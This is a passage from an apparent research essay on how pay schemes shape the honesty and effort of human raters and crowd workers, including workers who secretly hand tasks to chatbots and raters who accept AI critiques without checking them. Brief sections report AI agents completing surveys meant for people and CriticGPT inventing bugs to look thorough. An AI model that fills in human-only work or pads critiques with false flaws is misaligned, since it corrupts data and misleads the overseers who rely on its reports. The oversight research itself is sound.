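The third scheme in the planet experiment, payment by the mark, rewarded exaggeration directly. Accuracy wasn't checked and the limit was eight marks per graph, so a worker interested only in money would have made eight marks on every graph. Workers paid this way averaged 1.90 marks per graph, compared with 1.35 for workers paid by the minute. If the workers paid by the minute were marking honestly, those paid by the mark exaggerated about 8% as much as the rules allowed. Some of the extra marks may have been sincere, since Mao and colleagues suggest that a person paid by the mark might "see" more dips without intending to cheat.

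Workers paid by the mark drew 41% more marks than those paid by the minute but found slightly fewer of the planted dips. Their precision in the table is probably too high, because it seems to cover only the graphs with planted dips. A quarter of the graphs had dips, with at most six in each, so the average across all graphs was at most 1.5. Workers paid by the mark found 48.5% of the dips, which is at most 0.73 per graph, and drew 1.90 marks per graph. At most about 38% of their marks across all the graphs can therefore have been correct. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 55% for workers paid by the minute.

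People exaggerated much less than the theory predicts when there is a reward but no fine, but enough to spoil the data. It is unclear how long this restraint would last. Mechanical Turk workers generally expect somebody to evaluate their work, and raters who learned over several months that nobody did might exaggerate more. The extra pay was also large enough to notice. In a pilot that paid 4.5 cents a mark, workers averaged about $11 an hour, compared with $4.80 for those paid by the minute, and some made more than $30.

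Comparing pay schemes only by real output can miss this kind of dishonesty. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* describes a laboratory experiment in which people made words from anagrams over seven rounds and reported their own totals. Some earned a piece rate, some a bonus for reaching a target and some a bonus for beating others. The number of correct words was about the same under all three schemes, but the amount of over-claiming differed.

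### Workers who hand the task to a language model

Since late 2022, raters have been able to cut corners more easily by pasting the item into a chatbot and submitting the reply. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports two experiments from 2023. In the first, 161 people on Prolific summarised scientific abstracts without being told not to use AI. Judging by a classifier trained to recognise AI-written summaries, 33% to 35% of them had used a language model.

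Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people typed and pasted. They suspected people of using AI if they copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. This applied to 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, so the risk of having work rejected over the years had not kept such workers out. In the Mechanical Turk group, 41% had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person.

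The fall on Prolific from a third to 8% may not be a real decline, because the samples are small and the two studies used different tasks and different ways of detecting AI. Summarising an abstract is tedious and a model does it well, whereas giving an opinion on drones takes little effort. The gap between the two websites, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

Few workers admit to using a model. In the second of the 2023 experiments, strict tests of the text and of workers' behaviour identified 31 people as having used one, and 11 of them admitted it. In the 2025 survey, nobody on Prolific admitted it, though Xu and Malkin had promised that the answer would not affect payment. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said yes, but some of them may have been clicking at random.

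Asking people not to use AI helps to some extent. The second 2023 experiment divided 720 workers among nine combinations of requests and obstacles. The estimated rate of AI use was 28% with neither, and 16% with a direct request and the abstract shown as an image, which prevented copying. A vaguer request to summarise "in your own words" made no significant difference. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific workers to agree not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

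Obstacles can also lower the quality of the work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used a model. They also found that 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Blocking pasting did not necessarily make people who had used a chatbot to avoid the work start doing it. In the 2023 experiment, too, workers who received the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

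Requests not to use AI may matter more when the worker sends an AI agent, a program that can fill in the whole form. Xu and Malkin tried three agents in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent in 21 of 30. When the survey included a request for answers without AI, Claude completed none and Perplexity's agent completed seven. So a request that a dishonest worker would ignore can still stop the software, although agents have changed quickly since then and a worker can choose one that will complete the survey anyway.

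### Whether pay changes the use of AI

There is much less evidence about pay. Xu and Malkin doubled the length of their survey on Prolific and raised the payment from $1.25 to $2.50. Suspected use was 2% in the longer survey and 8% in the shorter one, but the difference was not significant. Because the hourly rate stayed at $15, the experiment tested the effect of survey length rather than higher pay.

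*ChatBench* (2025) tested how well people answered questions alone and with a chatbot supplied by the study. The researchers considered paying a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, on top of $5, but feared that it would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere. In a pilot with the bonus, accuracy was higher than without it in 19 of 27 comparisons. In 63 of the 66 cases where people corrected a wrong answer after using the supplied chatbot, their new answer matched the chatbot's, so they were probably not consulting another. This is only mild reassurance, because people who already have a chatbot have less reason to look elsewhere than people working alone.

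What a bonus rewards may matter more than its size. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches. Half had an AI assistant, which they had to consult at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. Some could earn a bonus for being more original than other participants, and others for meeting a standard of technical quality. People offered the originality bonus still consulted the assistant but copied less of its text. Copying would have made it harder to stand out from others who had the same assistant.

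A reward for confirmed flaws is more like the bonus for quality, because a real flaw earns *B* whether a rater or a model found it. To give raters a reason to look for themselves, an employer would have to pay more for flaws that a standard model misses. The adjusted form of peer prediction uses this idea, and the experiment by Jo and Raghavan gives it some indirect support. But they rewarded originality in creative writing, where anything different may count, while a rater can also be original by reporting flaws that don't exist.

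### What this means for older experiments

The Mechanical Turk experiments described so far, on both bonuses and base pay, appeared between 2009 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the workers in these experiments had no comparable tool to do the work for them. The results are still evidence about how people respond to money, but they are a poor guide to what the same pay schemes would produce on Mechanical Turk now.

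Suppose a bonus makes people who work unaided 10 percentage points more accurate and has no effect on those who paste answers from a model. The average improvement in a new experiment would be 1.6 points if 84% of workers pasted answers, and 9.2 points if 8% did. The bonus could also change how many people use a model. If the model is 20 points more accurate than the average worker, and the bonus persuades another tenth of workers to use it, accuracy rises by 2 points even though no one reads more carefully.

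Ho and colleagues found that a 5-cent bonus for proofreading was too small to pay for the effort of finding more typos. With a chatbot, the extra effort is a few seconds of copying, so 5 cents might now be enough, but the result would no longer measure attention. Experimenters also can no longer rely on time as a sign of effort, as Ho and colleagues did. In the 2025 survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else took about six, a difference that was not statistically significant.

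Simple checks still catch some of these workers. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected AI users may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. This suggests that golden questions still work against people who cheat lazily, but not against people who paste every question into a chatbot.

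The estimates of AI use come from writing tasks. The rate among raters who look for flaws could be higher or lower, and would be harder to measure, because a rater who reads a chatbot's opinion in another window and then ticks "no flaw" pastes nothing and leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

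## Experiments on pay when people work with an AI

Pasting an item into a chatbot is cheating when the employer wants the rater's own opinion, but many employers supply the AI themselves. The rater can then quickly accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work it out alone. Pay influences this choice even when raters follow the rules.

### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a short model. The AI's answer is right with probability P_AI. A person who ignores it and solves the item alone is right with probability P_H, at an effort cost of *c*. A right answer earns *γ* and a wrong one costs *β*, however the person arrived at it. Accepting the AI's answer brings an average of

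P_AI × *γ* − (1 − P_AI) × *β*,

and solving alone brings

P_H × *γ* − (1 − P_H) × *β* − *c*.

Accepting is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H − *c*/(*γ* + *β*).

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing and solving takes effort worth 1p. The last term is then one sixth, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 70% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 54% of the time. This is overreliance, but it doesn't require laziness or misplaced trust, because the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and is maximising their pay net of effort. Under flat pay, *γ* and *β* are both zero, and a person who cares only about money should accept anything the AI produces.

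Larger stakes shrink the bias but never remove it. Holstein and colleagues therefore propose a bonus *θ* for each right answer that a person reaches alone. Solving then earns an extra P_H × *θ* on average, which exactly covers the effort when

*θ* = *c*/P_H.

In the example, this is 1.4p. Difficult items need a larger bonus, since they take more effort and people earn it less often.

This bonus may lead people to solve more items than an employer wants. If solving an item takes 50 cents' worth of effort and makes a right answer one percentage point more likely, solving it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than $50. An employer who sets *γ* + *β* equal to the value of a right answer already gives people a reason to solve the items worth the effort. The bonus makes sense when the employer cannot afford to pay that much for every right answer, or wants people to keep practising.

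The model also leaves out a third option. A person can claim to be solving the item and then enter the AI's answer, which earns *γ* + *θ* instead of *γ* whenever the AI is right. If copying takes no effort, working honestly beats it only when P_AI is below

P_H − *c*/(*γ* + *θ* + *β*).

This has the same form as the original rule, so for anyone willing to copy, the bonus only increases the reward for right answers.

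### Testing a bonus for working alone

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific and gave them five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the label an image-recognition model suggested and whether the model's confidence was very low, low, high or very high. They could accept the label or solve the image themselves, in which case the label disappeared and they picked one of 16 categories. Because of the time limit, working longer on one image left less time for the others.

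The researchers selected ten images on which people usually did better than the model, ten on which the model did better and ten on which the two were about equal. They expected people and the model each to be right about half the time overall. They divided participants into three groups of 60 and paid them as follows.

| Group | Right answer, accepted from the AI | Right answer, solved alone |
|---|---|---|
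| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Bonus on every image | 3p | 6p |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 3p | 9p where the AI's confidence was below 50%, otherwise 3p |

Every participant could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 participation fee, with no deduction for wrong answers. To keep that maximum equal, the researchers halved the pay for accepting the AI's answer in both bonus groups. Solving an image alone therefore paid no more with a bonus on every image than with no bonus, so that scheme is better described as a pay cut for accepting the AI's answer.

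| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| "Independent" answers that copied the AI | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both schemes made people much less willing to accept the AI's answer. The selective bonus also directed them to the images that carried it, where they accepted the AI's answer 10% of the time, compared with 45% on the other images. Accuracy hardly changed overall, but it rose by 7 percentage points on images where people usually beat the AI. This is the most promising result, since employers most need human judgement on these images.

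People with the selective bonus completed the fewest images and reported more mental strain than those without a bonus. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image. An employer who pays for five minutes of work might prefer either of the other schemes, unless the extra right answers come on items where mistakes are especially expensive.

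Copying was most common when every image carried a bonus, as the extended model predicts. With *γ* and *θ* both at 3p, a right answer copied from the AI paid 6p, so copiers had the same incentive to think as people with no bonus. With the selective bonus, a right answer was worth 9p where the AI was unsure, which gave even copiers more reason to think about those images. Some participants described the tactic. One said that if they felt fairly sure and the AI agreed, they would choose to solve the image and take the extra money.

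However, the figures for copying also include honest answers, since a person and a good AI should both label a picture of a dog "dog". Holstein and colleagues do not specify whether the percentages are shares of all images or only of those that people chose to solve. If they are shares of all images, they would rise as people solved more images, even if nobody copied. In that case, about 35% of solved images would match the AI with no bonus and 52% with a bonus on every image, a smaller increase than the one in the table. People with the bonus also had more reason to solve images on which the AI was plainly right, and agreeing with it on those images is not a sign of cheating.

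The bonus on every image was probably too generous as well. The researchers assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, and set the bonus at 3p so that solving everything would pay the same as accepting everything. But people in that group solved most images themselves and still got through 27 in five minutes, or about 11 seconds each, so solving took less time than the researchers had assumed. Employers setting such a bonus would face the same difficulty, because they can rarely observe *c* or P_H.

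### Checking the statistics

Holstein and colleagues report that the selective bonus improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, with a *t* of 5.04. This statistic divides a difference by its standard error, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. They also give the size of the difference as *d* = 0.09, which means 9% of a standard deviation. These two numbers do not fit together. For two groups of *n* people each,

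*t* ≈ *d* × √(*n*/2),

which gives about 0.5 when *n* is 60. A *t* of 5.04 would require roughly 6,700 people in each group.

The explanation seems to be a weighting method that Holstein and colleagues describe in their appendix. Because some participants completed more images than others, the researchers gave more weight to people whose results they could measure more precisely. Someone who judged *k* images with accuracy *p* received a weight of *k*/(*p*(1 − *p*)). For 25 images and an accuracy of 64%, the weight is about 108, and 60 such people have a combined weight of about 6,500. This is close to the number of people needed to produce the reported *t*, so the test apparently treated each unit of weight as a separate participant. Weighting precise results more heavily is reasonable, but the test should still have used the actual number of participants.

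The table recalculates the main comparisons, counting each person once.

| Comparison with no bonus | *d* | Reported *t* | *t* with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, bonus on every image | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, selective bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Copied answers, bonus on every image | 1.68 | 42.8 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy on all images, bonus on every image | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
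| Accuracy on all images, selective bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI, selective bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The changes in acceptance and copying are far too large to be due to chance, but the changes in overall accuracy could be. Allowing for sampling error, the effect of the selective bonus on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 5. Even on images where people usually beat the AI, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 18. The gain measured on those images may be real, but a much larger experiment would be needed to establish it.

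Another problem with the claim that accuracy rose only where there was a bonus is that it rose almost as much where there was none. Compared with people who had no bonus, the selective group scored 1.3 points higher on images that carried the bonus and 1.0 point higher on the others. Holstein and colleagues treat the first difference as an effect and the second as noise because only the first was statistically significant.

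The weights also affect the acceptance rates, because people who nearly always or nearly never accepted the AI's answer counted for more. In the selective group the overall rate is 19.9%, but the rates for the three sets of ten images are 32%, 52% and 13%, which average 33%. The same average is 48% with no bonus and 21% with a bonus on every image. On this measure the selective bonus still clearly reduced acceptance, but by about 15 points instead of 31.

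There is good evidence that pay changes whether people accept an AI's answer, but little evidence that it makes the final answers better. An employer who used the acceptance rate as a sign of careless work would see a large improvement by that measure under either scheme.

### Raising the stakes

Few other experiments have examined pay in this setting. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 52 offered bonuses, usually for accuracy, and 8 did not mention incentives. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. A few studies deliberately varied pay, with mixed findings. Rewards affected overreliance in one study, while in another the amount at stake made no difference to how much people trusted a model.

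In the wider literature on overreliance, many participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and under the acceptance rule such people have no financial reason to think for themselves. Their results may reflect flat pay as much as trust in AI. But raters on a flat hourly wage are in a similar position, so the results may be quite realistic for them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested money and feedback in combination. They gave 450 people on Prolific reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rest had neither the incentive nor the feedback.

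| | No incentive or feedback | Incentive and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With the incentive, people became better at telling good advice from bad. They followed slightly more of the AI's right advice, so they had not simply grown more suspicious of it. But they still accepted more than half of its wrong advice. A faulty assistant also did at least as much damage with the incentive as without it, lowering accuracy by 19 points compared with no AI, versus 12 points among people without the incentive.

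The experiment always combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback may well explain much of the effect, since workers who see a few wrong answers in a row can tell that the assistant is unreliable. Feedback also helped workers draw boxes around faces in a study by Hettiachchi and colleagues.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the stakes without adding feedback. They asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and let them decline to answer. They chose a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments show how people treat bad advice, not how often they will get it. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer,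 lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The other participants' answers did not affect their pay.

The next table shows two of the experiments, each with about 850 people. In one, participants could ask for the AI's advice, and in the other the advice appeared automatically. Participants in both got a reminder of the stakes at every question.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
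|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Advice on request: answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Automatic advice: declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Automatic advice: answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Financial stakes helped a little. When advice was optional, people with money at stake asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for people without, and got more answers right. In an earlier experiment that explained the payments only once, stakes also raised accuracy among people with access to the AI, from 10% to 17%, but had no significant effect on how often they declined.

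Yet the AI hurt people's results far more than the stakes improved them. In the experiment with optional advice, people with both stakes and an AI were right on 16% of questions, declined 8% and were wrong on 76%. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People with stakes but no AI lost about 3 cents. They would have done better by declining every question they were less than 50% sure of, since a right answer earned as much as a wrong one cost.

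Misplaced confidence probably explains much of this. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake and access to the AI rated theirs at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without the AI. Someone with a 74% chance of being right would be correct to answer and would gain almost 5 cents a question on average. Raising both payments to $1 would not change their decision, because the break-even point would still be 50%. The acceptance rule assumes that people know how often the AI is right. When they greatly overestimate its accuracy, larger stakes help only if they lead people to check its answers.

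The researchers did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so it is unclear how those with money at stake avoided some of the errors. They may have searched the web or relied more on their own memory of the film. The stakes were also small. For raters, the closest equivalent to declining is an "unsure" verdict, and an employer who wants raters to admit doubt has to make that verdict pay better than a confident guess. These experiments suggest that even then, raters who have seen an AI's answer will seldom use it.

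### When an AI grades the work

Employers can also use an AI to decide who has earned a bonus. This is much cheaper than human review, but people may work differently if they expect an AI to judge them.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. Some expected a group of people to rate their message, and others expected an AI to rate it. In both conditions, some volunteers were offered performance pay of 1 cent per rating point, up to $1, plus $10 for writing one of the 20 best messages. The researchers measured how long people spent writing without telling the volunteers.

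Performance pay raised writing time by 42 seconds, or 14%, when people were the judges. Volunteers on performance pay wrote for about 23 seconds less when the judge was an AI rather than a person, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In a comparison planned in advance, the researchers divided volunteers by how much priority they thought the government should give to food shortages. Among those below the median, AI judging reduced writing time by 36 seconds without performance pay and 40 seconds with it, a fall of 12–14%. It had no detectable effect on volunteers who gave the issue higher priority.

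Pay therefore increased effort under both kinds of judge but did not close the gap between them. One likely reason is that volunteers thought the AI was worse at recognising a good message, so better work seemed less likely to be rewarded. This doubt accounted for about a quarter of the fall in writing time among less committed volunteers. Telling some volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic, emotionally powerful and relatable messages changed what they thought it was looking for, but not their effort or their opinion of its judgement.

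Writing for longer improved the messages only slightly, and AI judging had no clear effect on the quality of paid volunteers' messages. Raters who check work for a living may also react differently from volunteers writing for charity. But the result fits the idea that pride in the work can make up for a weak financial incentive.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested AI grading on ordinary paid work. They asked 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 images and paid $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. About half expected ChatGPT to grade their captions, and the rest expected a graduate student. Both kinds of grader later marked every caption out of 9, so the researchers could compare the two groups' work on the same scales.

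| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI grader wrote longer captions in less time. Human graders and ChatGPT both rated these captions worse than others of the same length, by 12–20% of a standard deviation. Without the adjustment for length, they disagreed, and the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. The human graders tended to give higher marks to longer captions, about one point more for every 100 characters, and to captions with pasted text. Whether AI grading made the work worse therefore depends on whether the employer wants detailed or concise captions.

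Pasting suggests that some participants used a chatbot, but it doesn't explain the lower quality, since human graders scored pasted captions higher. The evidence that AI grading encourages pasting is also weaker than it seems. The reported test appears to treat every caption as separate evidence, but a small number of people produced most of the pasted captions, with 26 of the 208 participants pasting text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. If the test counted people instead, the difference would be close to the threshold for statistical significance.

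Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 on AI grading, not counting a day spent writing and running the program. The human grading cost $6,480 and took three graduate students an average of 54 hours. Many employers would accept somewhat weaker captions to save that much. They may be less willing to accept weaker reports of flaws, because raters who pad their reports for an AI reviewer could raise more false alarms.

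## Being paid to accept an AI's critique

When raters only have to decide which of an AI's claims about flaws are true, a reward for confirmed flaws mostly pays them to agree with the AI. The temptation to agree without looking depends on how often the AI is right and whether anyone checks the raters' decisions.

### How a reward for flaws becomes a reward for agreement

Suppose an AI makes 100 claims about flaws in a batch of answers, and 60 of them are true. Checking a claim always reveals whether it is true, but takes time and effort worth 50 cents to the rater. The employer pays $1 for every claim the rater accepts and never reviews the claims afterward. A rater who accepts all the claims unread earns $100. A rater who checks them all and accepts only the true ones earns $60, or $10 after subtracting $50 for the time and effort.

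Now suppose the employer audits a random 20% of the claims and fines the rater *F* for each false claim they accepted. Audits will catch an average of 8 of the 40 false claims, so accepting everything earns $100 − 8*F*. This is less than $10 only if the fine exceeds $11.25, more than eleven times the reward. In general, if a share *p* of the claims is true, the employer audits a share *k* of them and each accepted claim earns *B*, the fine must exceed

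(*B* + *c*/(1 − *p*)) / *k*.

The fine must be larger when the AI is more accurate. If 95 of the 100 claims are true, the fine must exceed $55, because audits will catch, on average, only one false claim from a rater who accepts everything.

The employer could instead pay *r* for each right verdict, whether the rater accepts or rejects the claim. Accepting everything then earns 60*r*, while checking everything earns 100*r* − $50, so checking pays more only if *r* exceeds $1.25. If 95 of the claims are true, checking adds only five right verdicts, so *r* must exceed $10. The employer then pays $1,000 for a batch that takes $50 worth of effort to check, and $950 of the payment rewards verdicts the rater could have got right without reading anything. A fixed payment of a little over $50, with a deduction of a little over $10 for each wrong verdict, would create the same incentive for much less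 money, if raters are willing to risk the deductions.

The employer's minimum cost of checking follows from the same figures. If 60 of the 100 claims are true, $50 worth of effort removes 40 false ones, at $1.25 each. If 95 are true, the same effort removes only five, at $10 each, so an employer who loses less than $10 from a false claim is better off leaving the claims unchecked. Motivation becomes a problem when a false claim costs the employer more than that, but the employer cannot tell which raters are checking or cannot afford to reward them.

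### Ways to make checking pay

The table compares several schemes by the smallest payment or fine that makes checking worthwhile and by the total a rater who checks everything would receive. The totals leave out the cost of audits and of writing false claims.

| Scheme | Minimum with 60 true claims | Rater receives | Minimum with 95 true claims | Rater receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per accepted claim, 20% audited | fine of $11.25 | $60 | fine of $55 | $95 |
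| Reward for every right verdict | $1.25 | $125 | $10 | $1,000 |
| $1 per accepted claim, plus a reward for correct rejections | $2.25 | $150 | $11 | $150 |
| Reward for correct rejections only | $1.25 | $50 | $10 | $50 |
| $1 per accepted claim, ten false claims planted | fine of $10.50 | $60 | fine of $7 | $95 |

**Correct rejections.** A rater who rejects a false claim gives up the $1 for accepting it, so a reward for correct rejections has to replace that dollar as well as cover the effort of checking. Paying only for correct rejections is cheaper, but raters might then reject everything. To prevent this, the employer has to fine them more than 83 cents for each true claim they reject if 60 claims are true, or more than 53 cents if 95 are. Somebody also has to review each rejection. Raters can exploit claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. For example, one of CriticGPT's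 comments on the /safedir function was that it opens files only for reading. A rater could reject this as irrelevant and demand the reward, and reviewers might disagree about whether the rejection was correct. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a known bug, but much less on whether it contained trivial complaints.

Extra pay for flaws the AI missed gives raters a reason to read the work itself. Suppose a careful reading costs $5 and turns up a missed flaw in one answer out of ten. The bonus must then exceed $50 to make reading worthwhile, or $100 if a better AI misses half as many flaws. The bonus does nothing to remove the AI's false claims, because a rater can accept them all and then look for more flaws. Raters could also game it by deleting one of the AI's comments and retyping it as their own, which the employer can prevent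 by keeping the original critique. They could list minor points that the AI had sensibly left out, or run a second AI model and submit what it finds. Those flaws may be real, but the employer could have run the second model for less.

**Planted false claims.** The employer can add ten claims it knows are false and fine raters only for accepting those. With 95 true claims among the original 100, accepting everything earns $110 minus ten fines, while checking everything earns $95 and takes $55 worth of effort. Each fine must therefore exceed $7 to make checking worthwhile, far less than the $55 needed with random audits. The required fine falls as the AI improves because the number of planted claims stays at ten. Raters spend an extra $5 worth of effort on the planted claims, and the employer has to write them and keep them out of the training data. As with seeded flaws, raters may learn to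 recognise the fakes, so reusing false claims that the AI made and earlier raters caught helps.

**A first judgement.** The employer can have raters record their own verdict before they see the critique. This preserves an independent opinion and shows whether raters change their minds when the AI is wrong. But it uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. For the earlier coder, an independent review of one answer costs $50. If only the final report affects pay, the rater can write "no flaw" and wait for the critique. If the first judgement also affects pay, the employer again has to motivate unaided rating, with all the difficulties that rare flaws cause. Raters could also get the first judgement from an AI of their own.

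### Early experiments with AI critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, the text is about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the game. Raters who could use the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than raters without them. They also found the flaws that writers had hidden in misleading summaries 50% more often, which implies a rate of about 40% instead of 27%.

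Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model. They used about as many of its critiques as unassisted raters wrote. Since their total was 50% higher, they must have added only about half as many flaws of their own as unassisted raters found. If they had been paid for each flaw they reported, about two thirds of their earnings would have come from clicking "use" on the model's critiques. They may have stopped looking for flaws themselves, or the model may already have listed the ones they would have reported.

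McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, and relied heavily on inserted bugs to train it. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to use only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractor then compared several critiques of the code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and trained CriticGPT to score well with it. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to, so inserting bugs made the comparisons more reliable.

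Each contractor compared critiques that included their own description of the bug, and they typically rated that description more highly than independent reviewers did. An employer who pays extra for flaws the AI missed should therefore not let raters judge the value of their own discoveries.

CriticGPT's critiques could also be made more or less thorough. For each answer, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of predicted quality and a bonus for the number of passages criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that covered more of the serious problems but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring bugs, even though the human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs.

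When the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, contractors often left them unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones. The finished reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviews by people working alone. The contractors were therefore doing some checking, and they improved the critiques mainly by removing claims.

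The re-examination of "flawless" answers also suggests that reviewers did not accept every critique. In 76% of the cases where a critique named a problem, they either rejected the claim or thought the problem too minor to lower the rating much. Undue trust in the AI may still explain some of the lower ratings in the other 24%, since McAleese and colleagues do not report a separate check of the problems.

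AI critiques were less useful on harder code. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. An early version of the critic gave them no significant help because it often missed the bugs.

McAleese and colleagues do not report how contractors' pay depended on what they found, so the study cannot test the effect of paying people to accept an AI's critique. If contractors had earned $1 for each comment they kept, they might have deleted far fewer.

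### Trusting the AI when it is wrong

People can trust an AI too much even without a reward for agreeing. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

Google DeepMind's researchers have studied this problem in their work on rater assistance. In a 2024 talk, Bridgers explained that an AI fact-checker could raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate on the items the AI got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

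Jain and colleagues measured the effect using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. They focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

On these sentences, unassisted raters were right 67% of the time, and raters who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it selected were right 73% of the time. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did not do significantly better than unassisted raters. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for unassisted raters. But when it was wrong, their odds of being right were about half those of unassisted raters. Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI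 was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

An employer can therefore reduce the temptation to agree by hiding the AI's conclusion. For the /safedir function, the rater might see the documentation for startswith() and a list of similar directory names, but not the statement that the check is insecure. The drawback is that raters who saw the evidence took considerably longer over each sentence than unassisted raters.

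Jain and colleagues also tested a system that accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and sent the other sentences to people. Raters then need a smaller reward to make checking worthwhile, because the AI is wrong on 39.5% of the sentences they see, compared with 12.3% of the whole set. If each check costs 50 cents, the reward for a right verdict would have to exceed $1.27 instead of $4.07. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the AI's evidence. However, about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences that no person checked.

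The benefit of assistance also faded as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters judged 74% of the difficult sentences correctly, and the AI's evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70%.

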